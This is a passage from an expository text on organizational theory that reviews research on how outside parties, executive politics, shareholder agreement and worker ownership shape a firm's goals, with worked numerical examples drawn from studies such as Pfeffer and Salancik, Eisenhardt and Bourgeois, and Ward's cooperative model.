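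An outsider can influence an organization by strengthening the members who deal with that outsider, even without making any demand. In 1974 Pfeffer and Salancik published a study of this process in 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years. They asked each department head to rate every department's power on an eight-point scale. They then counted each department's representatives on university committees, and this measure correlated with the ratings at 0.61.

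They then examined each department's share of the general budget, which administrators could allocate more freely than grants for specific purposes. A department's teaching workload and its power both helped to predict its share. The more powerful the department, the less closely its budget followed its workload and student demand for its courses.

In a companion article the same year, Salancik and Pfeffer looked for the source of this power.

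| Characteristic of the department | Correlation with rated power |
|---|---|
| Share of faculty paid from restricted funds, such as outside grants | 0.76 |
| Share of restricted funds received | 0.72 |
| National rank | 0.66 |
| Number of graduate students | 0.62 |
| Total teaching | 0.30 |
| Undergraduate teaching | 0.14 |

University departments that brought in outside money had much more power than departments that merely taught a lot of undergraduates. A research agency that funds physics may not care how the university divides its general budget, but the agency's grants can help the physics department win a larger share.

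The correlations don't establish that grants cause power, because an excellent department is likely to attract both grants and respect. Controlling for such differences can matter a lot. Rated power correlated at 0.58 with success in obtaining the university's graduate fellowships, which department heads considered the scarcest resource in the study. The correlation fell to 0.25 once Salancik and Pfeffer controlled for objective criteria.

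Pfeffer and Moore (1980) repeated the budget study on two campuses of the University of California. Other things equal, a department with ten percentage points more of the grants had about 1.3 points more committee representation, which was associated with only about 0.3 points more of the budget. (This calculation multiplies two of their coefficients, 0.131 and 0.216, and treats all three measures as shares.) Enrolment mattered considerably more. Outside money therefore seems to increase a department's budget through committee representation, but on these figures the effect is small.

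Outsiders may have more influence when money is short. Hills and Mahoney (1978) compared years of plenty and scarcity at the University of Minnesota, where some departments and schools had external advisory boards. Having a board predicted a larger discretionary budget increase in both periods, but the standardized coefficient was 0.41 in the years of scarcity and only 0.14 in the years of plenty. Representation on internal committees did not predict a larger increase in either period. When administrators cannot fund every request, they may be reluctant to turn down a department with influential outside supporters.

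### Customers who steer investment

Customers can similarly influence which products a company develops. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, studied the makers of computer disk drives. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all except IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995.

The leading firms could develop demanding new technologies when their main customers wanted them, but they often failed to develop simpler drives that at first suited only new markets. Christensen and Bower attribute this to how a proposal gains support inside a company. Engineers may build a promising prototype, but they need marketing managers to forecast sales and senior managers to provide money. A marketing manager who asks the company's biggest customers about a drive they have no use for will forecast low sales. The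 engineers then lose people and money to a project that those customers do want.

Customers can influence which projects a firm pursues without threatening anyone. An ambitious manager has good reason to back a product with known buyers, because a failed project could hurt her career. Later, the simpler disk drives improve enough to meet the established customers' needs too, and the newer firms that make them take over the main market.

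A profit maximizer would also listen to its largest customers, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that customers diverted these firms from profit. If the new market looked small and uncertain, rejecting the simpler drive may have been a sensible decision that turned out badly. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether managers turned down projects they expected to be more profitable. Christensen and Bower do show, though, that people well below the board can shape a firm's priorities by filtering proposals.

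### What lenders obtain after a broken covenant

Loans offer a cleaner way to study outside influence, because the contract defines when the lender's power increases. A loan covenant is a condition the borrower promises to meet, such as keeping its debt below 3.5 times its yearly earnings. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can usually demand early repayment. Most lenders don't want to do this, but they can ask for changes in return for waiving the breach.

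Suppose one company's debt is 3.4 times its earnings and another's is 3.6 times, and only the second company's bank can demand its money back. The two businesses may be in nearly the same condition, so if the second company cuts its investment much more than the first, the bank's new power is a likely reason.

Chava and Roberts (2008) used this kind of comparison in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* and found that investment fell sharply after firms broke a covenant. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that firms also made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debt and paid less to shareholders after a violation. They were also more likely to replace their chief executive, which can change the dominant coalition.

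This is stronger evidence of outside control than the university correlations, because a small difference in a financial ratio gives the lender much more power. But firms can sometimes adjust their accounts to avoid a breach, so those just on either side of the limit may not be perfectly comparable.

It is less clear whether the lenders changed the firms' goals. Nini, Smith and Sufi found that operating performance and share prices improved after covenant violations, so lenders may have stopped managers from spending on projects that were bad for shareholders too. If so, the lenders pushed the firms closer to the textbook goal of profit, against the managers' wishes.

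### Unequal dependence and mutual dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik used "interdependence" for two different things, which Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) separated in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*. Power imbalance is the difference between two organizations' dependences on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum of those dependences.

Suppose we could score dependence from 0 to 10. If a small parts maker depends on a car company at 8, and the car company depends on it at 2, their power imbalance is the difference, 6, and their mutual dependence is the sum, 10. Two firms that each depend on the other at 8 have no imbalance and a mutual dependence of 16.

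The parts maker has a reason to want a merger, since it would no longer face the car company's demands as an outsider. But the car company benefits from the present arrangement and can refuse. When both firms depend heavily on each other, both can gain from a secure relationship. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain the argument, this joint dependence makes it easier for the weaker firm to overcome its partner's resistance.

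Casciaro and Piskorski tested this on mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more common, while power imbalance made them less common. The organizations that most need to escape an outsider's control may be the least able to do so by merging, and may have to comply.

In a broader review, *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens combined 147 studies of mergers, alliances, joint ventures, shared directors and bringing production in-house. They found no such contrast between power imbalance and mutual dependence, which both had an average correlation of 0.10 with forming these arrangements.

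The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. If the parts maker's dependence rises from 8 to 9 and the car company's stays at 2, the imbalance rises by one, and so does the sum, which measures mutual dependence. A simple correlation for imbalance can therefore include some of the effect of mutual dependence. The survey also included alliances, which a stronger partner has less reason to refuse than a merger.

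Drees and Heugens found that, consistent with the theory, dependence predicted every type of arrangement, but only weakly. The average correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.17, so dependence accounts for at most about 3% of the variation. They point out that other major theories of organizations do no better. Alliances and shared directors were also associated with greater autonomy (more freedom from outside demands), whereas joint ventures and mergers showed no clear link to autonomy after Drees and Heugens controlled for other factors.

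These studies mostly test how organizations try to manage outsiders. They provide much less evidence on whether the outsiders get the policies they want, which is the part of the theory that matters most for explaining a firm's goals.

### Measuring dependence without assuming influence

Emerson's equation can't be tested if the only evidence of a retailer's power is that the appliance company did what it asked. As with the participation condition, researchers need separate evidence, so they have to measure how much the company needs what the retailer provides and what alternatives it has.

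Under Emerson's definitions, researchers can measure dependence separately from outcomes, but he deliberately gave no standard way to do so because he wanted the definitions to cover friendships as well as treaties between nations. Early researchers on firms often used government figures on how much industries buy from each other and how few companies dominate each industry. Those figures don't depend on who got their way, so using them avoids the circular reasoning of inferring power from an outcome and then using that power to explain the outcome.

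Industry-level data can also mislead. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors most often in moderately concentrated industries. Davis and Cobb object that US law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. The government's "chemicals" category included makers of drugs, soap and paint, so a director who served a drug company and a paint company would seem to link two competitors. More generally, a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms within them.

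Influence is also hard to observe. If the appliance company's managers know that the retailer hates late deliveries, they may build the warehouse before the retailer asks. A researcher looking for demands and concessions would find neither, but counting every warehouse as a concession would assume the influence the researcher wants to measure. Broken loan covenants are useful partly because researchers can compare the firm before and after the breach.

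The theory's popularity is a poor guide to how well researchers have tested it. Wry and colleagues examined every article that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011. Most mentioned it only in passing, to acknowledge power, resources or the environment. Pfeffer complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. Researchers still use it, though, and Levinthal and Pham's 2024 simulation cites the Illinois budget study as support for the link between power and resources.

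Wry and colleagues think researchers have most neglected the conflict among outsiders who want different things from the same organization. They recommend starting with a particular decision, then working out who cares about it, what each party controls, and how the parties are connected. On whether to close the appliance company's old factory, the bank and the local government may want opposite outcomes while the retailer doesn't get involved. On how many models to sell, the retailer may matter most and the local government not at all. A single ranking of the outsiders from strongest to weakest would therefore probably be wrong for at least one of these decisions.

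## What field studies found about politics in strategic decisions

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how the members of a firm bargain by picking one decision, such as whether to close a factory, and finding out who took part, what each person wanted and how they tried to get it. These studies come closer than any others to observing the bargaining that Cyert and March described, but most cover only a few firms and depend on what managers were willing to tell the researchers.

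### From one computer to 150 decisions

*Observation of a Business Decision* (Cyert, Simon and Trow, 1956), one of the first of these studies, followed a company that was considering electronic data-processing equipment, which was then very new. Cyert and colleagues pointed out that managers often have to search for the problems that deserve attention, whereas a textbook decision maker starts with a problem and a list of options. A manager who gets her colleagues to look into computers instead of late deliveries has therefore influenced the firm before anyone compares plans. But the paper was a preliminary report on a single company, and it dealt more with how managers search than with conflict among them.

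Another computer purchase involved much more fighting. Andrew Pettigrew studied it for *The Politics of Organizational Decision-Making* (1973), using observation inside a British retail firm, interviews and company documents. One manager stood between the board on one side and the technical staff and computer manufacturers on the other. He favoured one manufacturer, and the information he passed to the board helped its case. The directors made the final choice largely from the information he had let through. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, also mention agenda control and behind-the-scenes coalitions among the tactics Pettigrew found.

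Because Pettigrew observed the firm directly, he could notice things that managers might have forgotten or denied in an interview, but he couldn't tell from one firm how common they were. David Hickson, who had earlier helped develop the theory that departments gain power by coping with uncertainty, led a team at the University of Bradford that took the opposite approach. They collected 150 decisions from 30 British organizations and published the results as *Top Decisions* in 1986.

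The Bradford team found three typical paths. "Sporadic" decisions stopped and started, with delays, informal arguments and information of uneven quality. "Fluid" decisions went through formal meetings fairly quickly. "Constricted" decisions stayed in established channels, where managers could rely on familiar experts and figures. The sporadic path was typical of complex matters on which powerful interests disagreed. The appliance company might therefore spend eighteen months fighting over its old factory and then settle next year's prices in two meetings. A researcher who studied only the factory decision would then greatly overestimate how political the company is.

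The team covered so many decisions mainly by interviewing managers about past events. Managers who know how a decision turned out may wrongly remember supporting the plan that worked, and they probably remember a long quarrel better than a dull meeting.

Sarah Kaplan avoided some of this problem by spending months inside a maker of communications equipment in the early 2000s, after its market had collapsed. In *Framing Contests* (2008) she described managers who disagreed about what kind of problem they had, much as the former engineer in the earlier dishwasher example blamed falling sales on an ageing design while the former sales manager blamed a shortage of retailers. Kaplan found that these managers worked hard to get colleagues to see the problem their way, and that the most skilful of them shaped the view that prevailed.

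In the examples of vote trading, each department knew what every project was worth to it. Kaplan's study adds the possibility that one department persuades another to change its view. If the engineer convinces the finance director that the design is at fault, the finance director may support a new model without getting anything in return. The firm she studied faced unusual uncertainty, however, and such persuasion may be harder where the figures are clear.

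### Eight makers of small computers

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois studied eight privately held firms in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1984 and 1985, when the microcomputer industry was changing very fast. They interviewed every member of each top management team, usually for about 90 minutes, and traced one major decision in each firm. They also asked the executives to rate one another's influence and to say how often they formed alliances with each colleague.

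They defined politics as the observable, but often covert, actions by which executives increase their power to influence a decision. These include forming coalitions behind the scenes, lobbying in private, withholding information and controlling the agenda. Arguing openly in a meeting, with all the information shared, does not count, however fierce the argument. A sales director who tells the board that he wants twelve models and explains why is not engaging in politics in this sense unless he does something like hide what it costs to store them. The definition therefore leaves out much of what Cyert and March called bargaining.

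| Firm | Leader's power (0–10) | Lead over next executive | Frequency of alliances (0–10) | Executives in stable coalitions | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 100% | Flat |
| Alpha | 9.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 80% | Sales down 1%, profitable |
| Cowboy | 9.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 85% | Closed |
| Neutron | 9.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 30% | Bankrupt |
| Omicron | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 33% | Sales up 50% |
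| Promise | 8.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0% | Sales up 500% from a small base |
| Forefront | 8.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0% | Went public |
| Zap | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0% | Sales up 50%, went public |

The four firms with the most dominant leaders were also the most political. One executive at First compared the chairman's decisions to God's, and several vice presidents there held what they called "outlaw staff meetings" without him. At Alpha, the president gave out information piecemeal, so his subordinates met in secret to put the pieces together. These executives thought politics was the only way to get anything done, though they don't seem to have enjoyed it.

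Disagreement alone did not lead to politics. Zap's executives disagreed more than any other team, but they argued in meetings and let the president decide if they couldn't agree. One vice president who lost the argument over how to raise money said lobbying wasn't a good use of time. March had traced politics in firms to conflict between departments, but Eisenhardt and Bourgeois concluded that conflict leads to politics only when power is concentrated at the top.

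The firms don't divide cleanly into political and less political groups. Forefront and Alpha had nearly the same alliance scores, 4.4 and 4.5, but the researchers put them in different groups because they found private lobbying and withheld information at Alpha and not at Forefront. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on interviews rather than the scores.

### Do alliances shift from issue to issue?

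Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found that alliances in the political firms were stable. Executives kept going back to the same one or two allies, and when those allies weren't interested in an issue, the executives usually dropped it or carried on alone. Many theorists have expected real alliances to be more fluid, with people joining forces on one issue and separating once they have settled it. Alliances were similarly fluid in the earlier example of three departments dividing €90 million, where any alliance could break up because the excluded department always had something better to offer one of its members.

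At a company called First, all the vice presidents opposed the chairman's plan to change the company's name. The vice presidents of marketing and finance opposed it most actively, but they never joined forces because, the finance vice president explained, they usually disagreed. Each turned instead to his usual partner, who was too busy to help. At Alpha, the heads of research and sales both opposed a plan to build a product compatible with IBM's computers, but the head of research thought the head of sales favoured it.

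The €90 million example assumes that the research department knows what to offer the sales department. If executives don't even know who agrees with them, they will miss many of the deals that would break up existing alliances, so the endless cycling in the example is less likely in practice.

The researchers counted two executives as a stable coalition if they rated the frequency of their alliances at 7 or more out of 10 on average. They found nine such coalitions, two of which had three members. In eight of the nine, the members had something in common, such as age, rank, neighbouring offices or past work together. The vice presidents of finance and manufacturing at First were school friends and at least 15 years younger than the rest of the team. Sales and marketing had adjoining offices about a mile from everyone else.

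Eight out of nine is weak evidence that shared characteristics influenced the alliances, because many pairs would match by chance. Suppose there are five such characteristics, and any two executives have a one in four chance of sharing each. The chance that they share at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Departmental interests could also explain some of the pairs. Sales and marketing were allied at Neutron too, where the researchers identified no personal similarity, and both departments have an obvious reason to want a product customers will buy.

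Eisenhardt and Bourgeois didn't claim that similarity was enough to create a coalition. Some executives at Forefront, Zap and Promise had attended the same school, previously worked for the same employer or had offices on the same corridor, but they formed no stable coalitions. Coalitions also seem to take time to form and dissolve. Neutron's team was political but had just one stable coalition, and its president had been there for only six months. Omicron had recently replaced a domineering chief executive with an easygoing one. Its executives reported less politics, but one coalition, which included the co-founders, was still intact.

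Even in the political firms, executives sometimes worked across these lines. The outlaw meetings at First brought together the same marketing and finance executives who failed to cooperate over the name. Alpha's secret meetings led the president to hold regular staff meetings. A shared grievance against the boss could apparently unite people who would not seek each other's support on ordinary issues.

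The study can't really show how alliances change from one issue to the next, because it followed only one decision per firm. Executives rated how often they had allied with each colleague in general, and they may well have thought first of their friends. A better test would record who supported whom on many decisions by the same team. The Bradford results suggest that the people involved would differ from one decision to another.

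Fixed alliances wouldn't refute Cyert and March's theory, because they expected budgets and precedents to keep most bargains stable. Their theory is harder to reconcile with the evidence that executives chose allies out of habit or friendship without finding out who wanted the same policy.

### Who gets the money

Interviews show how executives try to gain influence, but budgets are better evidence of whether they succeed. The University of Illinois study found that powerful departments got more of the general budget. Economists have since examined how companies divide investment money among their divisions.

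For *Opening the Black Box* (2010), Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner obtained the internal accounts of a conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees. A total of 43 people ran its 20 business units between 2002 and 2006. Unit managers proposed investments in January, negotiated with their superiors and then the executive board, and got an approved budget in October or November. Once the budget year began, they needed separate approval for any large project. This second stage was quicker and less formal, and the board considered a manager's reputation as well as the figures.

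The units usually asked for more than they needed. They invested less than their approved budget about 83% of the time. Glaser and colleagues found no significant link between this padding and a manager's power, so nearly all managers seem to have padded their requests.

The padding became useful when the company suddenly had more cash. Headquarters sold stakes in other companies eight times during the period, mostly in businesses unrelated to the units' own. The average sale brought in about two and a half times what the conglomerate invested in a year. Managers had not known about this money when they made their plans, but they could use the unspent part of their budgets to justify new projects. After these windfalls, the more powerful and better connected managers increased their investment by about 40% more than their colleagues did.

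Glaser and colleagues measured power in several ways, including how long a manager had held senior posts and whether he shared the chief executive's native language, country of residence, university or field of study. They compared actual investment with planned investment because the plan should already reflect how good a unit's opportunities are. Suppose the pump and motor units each planned to invest €50 million, and the company then receives a windfall. If the pump unit invests much more than the motor unit, better prospects at the time of planning can't easily explain the difference.

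A windfall is a sudden increase in what Cyert and March called organizational slack, so the study shows rather directly who gets the surplus once the coalition's members have received their minimums. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), reports that the powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse. That counts against the idea that these managers got more money because they were better at using it. The study covers only one company, though its investment habits resembled those of other large conglomerates.

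Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, looked for the same pattern in large American companies in the S&P 500. They recorded whether division managers had ties to the chief executive through earlier jobs, education or non-profit organizations. A manager whose ties were one standard deviation stronger got 8.5% more capital, or about $5.3 million a year for a typical division. These ties mattered more than seniority or a seat on the board.

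A chief executive's friends might run well-funded divisions because she put them in charge of divisions that already got a lot of money, or because she favoured them afterwards. Duchin and Sosyura separated the two by looking at what happened when the chief executive changed. Suppose Petra runs pumps and studied with the old chief executive, while Omar runs motors and studied with the new one. If money moves from pumps to motors after the change while both managers stay in their jobs, their ties probably affected the allocation. On this evidence, appointments accounted for about a third of the extra capital and later allocations for the rest.

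The test also bears on whether alliances are stable. Petra keeps the same university friends for life, but her influence depends on who runs the company. The company can therefore suddenly change whose projects it supports even when personal ties last.

Other researchers have found similar advantages. Gaspar and Massa (2011), in *The Role of Commonality between CEO and Divisional Managers*, found that connected managers' divisions received more investment and suffered less from shortfalls in their own cash flow. Obermann and co-authors estimated that a connected division manager was about 40% less likely to leave in a way that looked involuntary. Poor results predicted departure only for unconnected managers.

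These findings don't show that connected managers got their capital by political means. A chief executive may trust an old colleague's forecasts because she knows how he thinks. Duchin and Sosyura found signs of both favouritism and better information. Connections were associated with less efficient investment and lower company value where shareholders had little control over managers, but with better investment and higher value where outsiders found the company hard to assess. Benz, Demerjian and colleagues (2023) found that more able division managers also received much more capital, and that this extra capital made their firms more valuable.

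### Does politics harm performance?

All four of the political computer makers did worse than the other four in the period after the study. If performance had nothing to do with politics, such a clean split would occur by chance only once in 70 times. But Eisenhardt and Bourgeois drew their hypotheses from these same eight firms, and researchers who compare eight firms on many characteristics are likely to find one that separates the successes from the failures. The split is therefore a good reason to test the hypotheses on other firms, but much weaker evidence that they are true.

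Their interviews suggest that politics could do harm by distracting executives from their jobs. The vice president of marketing at First spent a lot of time lobbying the president and arranging for consultants to address the chairman. Meanwhile, the company's distributors were invading one another's territories and starting price wars, and it was his job to sort this out. Politics also kept information from people who needed it. First's chairman kept considering the new name privately after his vice presidents thought he had dropped it, and raised it again only three weeks before the decision. In an industry where products quickly became obsolete, such delays and surprises could be expensive. Levinthal and Pham's simulation, in which power struggles sometimes helped a firm adapt, didn't include anyone who hid information.

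Weak performance could also lead to politics. Neutron was already weak when it hired a president to take charge. He concentrated power in his own hands, and the team became political. *We are in this together- or aren't we?* (2020), a theoretical paper, similarly proposes that results that differ from a firm's aspiration level trigger changes between and within its coalitions.

Omicron provides the strongest evidence that politics causes poor performance. Sales were flat and the company was losing money when the new chief executive arrived. Politics declined, and over the next year sales rose by half and the company became profitable. But a new chief executive changes many things at once, and companies that replace their leader in a very bad year often do better afterwards whoever takes over. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois also note that concentrated power could affect performance in ways unrelated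 to politics.

The choice of firms makes these explanations harder to separate. Five of the eight, including all four political ones, had flat or falling sales at the time of the interviews. To see whether politics does harm by itself, we would also want political teams in thriving companies. Executives of a failing company may also describe their colleagues as schemers because the company is failing. The researchers reduced this risk by interviewing whole teams and asking about facts and events. The executives agreed on when and how each decision was made, but that doesn't make their opinions of one another reliable.

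Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, avoided part of the problem by asking whether each decision succeeded instead of whether the firm did. They followed 52 decisions in 24 companies over time and controlled for how favourable the environment was and how well managers carried out the decision. Decisions that involved more political behaviour were less successful. The politics came before the failure, so the failure can't have caused it. But the difficulty of the decision could have caused both, since managers have more to fight about when nobody knows what will work, and such decisions are also more likely to fail.

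For *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making* (2019), Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues surveyed two top managers at each of 117 British firms about one decision. One manager described the politics and the other judged the quality of the decision, so a single disgruntled manager couldn't produce the link between politics and quality. Decisions that involved more politics were again worse on average. But the harm was smaller where executives shared power, and smaller still where they were used to working closely together. In teams that scored highest on either characteristic, politics had no statistically significant effect.

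These results agree fairly well with those from the computer makers, since concentrated power goes with more politics in one study and with more harmful politics in the other. Neither study shows that sharing power would improve a particular firm's decisions. Shepherd and colleagues asked about the politics and the quality of each decision at the same time, after the decision was over, and the manager who judged its quality had usually helped to make it. They also approached 5,968 firms and ended up with 117. A bitterly divided team would probably not have supplied two executives to fill in the questionnaires, so the survey may have missed the firms where politics does the most damage.

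## How ownership and board rules change what a firm pursues

The executives in these studies competed for influence under rules they mostly had not chosen. In a typical company, shareholders elect the board and keep whatever is left after the firm pays everyone else, while workers, suppliers and lenders have only their contracts. The textbook argument that shareholders with different tastes can agree on a single goal depends on what they can buy, sell and borrow.

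### When shareholders agree

Rosa, who is retired, and Emil, who is saving for his old age, each own half of a small company with €200,000 in cash. The company can pay each of them €100,000 today, or it can buy a machine that is certain to bring in €242,000 next year. Both owners can lend and borrow at 10%.

Rosa wants to spend now and Emil is happy to wait, but both are better off if the company buys the machine instead of paying the dividend. Rosa's half will bring her €121,000 next year, and she can borrow €110,000 against it today. Emil will also get €121,000 next year, compared with €110,000 if he took the dividend and put it in the bank. The machine makes the company worth €220,000 today instead of €200,000, so the managers can choose it without knowing how patient either owner is. Economists call this result Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher, because it separates what a firm should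 produce from when its owners want to consume.

When the future is uncertain, the argument also requires complete markets, in which people can buy or sell, at a known price, a claim that pays money in any given circumstance. Suppose a company can build either a warehouse that pays each shareholder €1,000 next year or irrigation equipment that pays €2,200 if the year is dry and nothing if it is wet. A farmer whose crops fail in dry years may prefer the equipment, while a teacher may prefer the warehouse. If both could trade drought insurance at a market price, they would both choose whichever project was worth more at that price, and the farmer could buy protection separately. Without such a market, they may vote against each other.

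Owners can disagree even when nothing is uncertain. If nobody will buy Rosa's shares and her bank charges 25% interest, her half of the machine is worth only €96,800 to her today, so she prefers the dividend. Owners who are also customers may disagree with the other owners too. A woman who owns a laundry and some shares in the local water company might gain €1,000 in dividends from a higher water price but pay €1,500 more for water, so she would vote against the higher price even though it is more profitable for the company.

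*On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (Hart, 1979) showed that even without complete markets, shareholders will want their firm to maximize the market value of its shares if each firm is negligible compared with the whole economy. This condition holds for many firms but is unlikely to hold for a water company with a local monopoly. Shareholders who agree on the goal can still disagree about which plan would achieve it.

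All of this assumes that shareholders care only about what they can buy. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, considered owners who also care about harm to other people. Suppose a chemical company can earn an extra €10 million by releasing waste into a river. If cleaning the river cost €5 million, the company could make as much money as possible and leave its shareholders to pay for the clean-up out of their dividends. But if the clean-up cost €30 million, it would be much cheaper not to pollute, and only the company can prevent the pollution. Shareholders who care enough about the river will want it to give up the €10 million, even though its shares will be worth less.

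Hart and Zingales proposed that shareholders vote on companies' environmental and social policies. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they argued that some shareholders press for measures that may lower market value partly because they care about more than market value. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*, Hart and Zingales see no downside to asking shareholders, because those who care only about profit will vote such proposals down.

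That seems too optimistic when shareholders differ. Suppose the chemical company has 100 equal shareholders, so keeping the river clean costs each of them €100,000. If 51 of them value a clean river at €110,000 and the other 49 don't care about it, the proposal passes. The majority gain €510,000 altogether and the minority lose €4.9 million. The people downstream may gain far more than that, so the decision could still be a good one. But the majority imposes it on the minority, whereas market value was attractive as a goal because shareholders would agree on it unanimously.

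### Why owners often resemble one another

Groups other than shareholders can own a firm. Savers and borrowers control credit unions, and customers control food cooperatives (Pencavel, *Worker Cooperatives*, 2018). The Associated Press belongs to newspapers and broadcasters that use its reports.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann tried to explain this variety in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Every group of owners has to supervise the managers, bear the risk of losses and make decisions together. Hansmann thought the difficulty of making decisions together was especially important. If owners want different things, they spend time arguing, form factions and may choose policies that suit a majority but harm the firm. Ownership therefore tends to go to a group whose members have similar interests, unless other drawbacks outweigh this advantage.

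If workers owned the appliance company, those at the old factory would want to keep it open, while those at the new factory might prefer to close the old one and share the savings. Engineers and packers would have to agree on how much more an engineer should earn. Shareholders usually have less to argue about, because each share receives the same dividend. Partners in a law firm often do similar work for similar pay, which may be why lawyers can own their firms together more easily than the staff of an appliance company could.

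Ownership can also produce similar interests. A cooperative may pay everyone the same to avoid quarrels, and an observer could then mistake equal pay for the reason it became a cooperative. Workers may also have too little money to buy a factory, or be unwilling to put their savings and their job in the same firm. So the rarity of worker-owned car companies doesn't by itself show that disagreement is the obstacle. Volkswagen has lasted a long time with Lower Saxony among its owners, even if that makes closing a plant harder.

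### Ward's worker-owned firm

Even workers who all agree with one another might run a firm differently from shareholders. Ward's *The Firm in Illyria* (1958, reprinted 1977) models a firm whose workers share its income equally and want the highest possible income per member. Illyria was an ancient region that included part of the former Yugoslavia, where workers formally managed state-owned firms. Law's *The Illyrian Firm and Fellner's Union‐Management Model* (1977) describes Ward's article as the start of a considerable literature on how such firms behave.

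Suppose a cooperative with L members produces 10√L units, sells them at a price of p and pays a fixed rent of 100. Its income per member is

y = (10p√L − 100) / L.

This is highest when one more member would leave it unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives 5p√L = 100, so

L = (100/5p)².

At a price of 2, the best size is 100 members. Together they earn 200, pay 100 in rent and take home 1 each. If the price rises to 2.5, the best size falls to 64 members, who take home about 1.56 each.

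A profit maximizer that pays a wage of 1 does the opposite. It hires until the last worker adds 1 to revenue, which happens at L = 25p². It also has 100 workers when the price is 2, but it expands to about 156 when the price rises to 2.5.

After the price rises, the hundredth worker adds about 1.25 to the revenue of either firm. The profit maximizer pays her only 1, so it wants to hire more workers. The cooperative gives her an equal share, which is now 1.5, so the other members would each have slightly more if she left. If the rent rose to 120 while the price stayed at 2, the cooperative would instead want to grow to 144 members, because more people could share the rent. The profit maximizer would keep its 100 workers, since it owes the same rent however many it employs.

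Many economists found these results perverse. If every firm in an industry worked like this, good news for the industry would reduce its output. In the extreme case of no rent, the model also has the odd implication that members would want the cooperative to be as small as possible.

### Why members might not vote for expulsion

To shrink from 100 members to 64, the cooperative would have to expel 36 people who can vote on the decision. Suppose the members draw lots, and those who leave find jobs elsewhere at a wage of 1. Each member then has a 64% chance of earning 1.56 and a 36% chance of earning 1, for an average of 1.36. If everyone stays, each earns 1.5 for certain. Members who don't know who will have to leave should therefore vote to keep everyone.

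If 64 members know they are safe, they could outvote the other 36 and expel them. But each of the 64 would gain only about 0.06, while each of the 36 would lose 0.5. The 36 could easily offer the majority more than it would gain by expelling them, and friendship or fear of being next may make even that offer unnecessary.

The cooperative could also hire 56 people at a wage of 1 without making them members. It would then produce as much as the profit maximizer, and its 100 members would take home about 1.56 each, the same as the 64 would get after expelling their colleagues. Selling memberships to newcomers at a high enough price would have a similar effect. Theorists seem to have taken the problem seriously. The contents list of the collection *The Economics of Worker Cooperatives* includes "Are Labor-Managers Really Perverse?" (1979) by Steinherr and Thisse and "Workers' Enterprises are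 not Perverse" (1987) by Sertel.

The table compares three ways of responding to a change in price.

| Price | Ward's cooperative | Cooperative that keeps its members | Profit maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 156 members at 0.64 | 100 members at 0.60 | 64 workers at 1 |
| 2 | 100 members at 1 | 100 members at 1 | 100 workers at 1 |
| 2.5 | 64 members at 1.56 | 100 members at 1.50 | 156 workers at 1 |

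When the price falls to 1.6, Ward's cooperative would like 56 more members, because adding them would raise each member's pay from 0.60 to 0.64. But few people will join for 0.64 if other employers pay 1, while existing members may stay for 0.60 if jobs are scarce. So in practice we might expect a cooperative's pay to move with the price while its membership stays about the same.

### What real cooperatives do

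Worker-owned plywood mills operated alongside conventional ones in the American Pacific Northwest for decades, which makes the industry a good test of how ownership affects a firm. Craig and Pencavel (1995) explain that nearly all the owners of these cooperatives worked in them and most of the workers were owners. They compared the cooperatives with unionized and non-union mills to avoid mistaking the effect of a union for the effect of ownership.

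Plywood prices also moved a lot. In the industry figures that Craig and Pencavel compiled, the price rose from $55.7 in 1967 to $74.0 in 1968, or by about a third. In the example above, a rise of that size would make Ward's cooperative shed 43% of its members. (Timber prices rose by about half in the same year, so the mills can't have kept the whole gain.)

Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, found that the cooperatives were more inclined to adjust pay than employment. This fits the middle column of the table much better than Ward's, though it doesn't rule out a mild version of his effect, in which members are a little slow to admit newcomers in good years. Craig and Pencavel also found that buying a membership had been extremely profitable. If members had sold memberships at full value, buyers would have earned no more than on other investments. So the market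 in memberships, which could in theory make a cooperative expand like a profit maximizer, seems to have worked imperfectly.

These mills were the largest and most durable worker-owned firms in American manufacturing, and cooperatives that expelled their members may not have lasted. Evidence from other countries helps with this problem. In Italy, John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found that cooperatives had lower and more variable pay than conventional firms, but steadier employment. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, cite work by Burdín and Dean showing that worker-managed firms in Uruguay tend to give priority to employment growth, which is nearly the reverse of what Ward's members would want.

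Ownership therefore seems to change what a firm pursues. When prices fall, conventional firms tend to cut jobs rather than pay, while cooperatives tend to do the opposite. Ward was probably right to expect a difference but wrong about what members want, because he assumed they had no interest in keeping their own jobs or their colleagues'. A cooperative may still follow a single objective, such as maximizing the average income of everyone who was a member before the price changed.

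### Workers on the board

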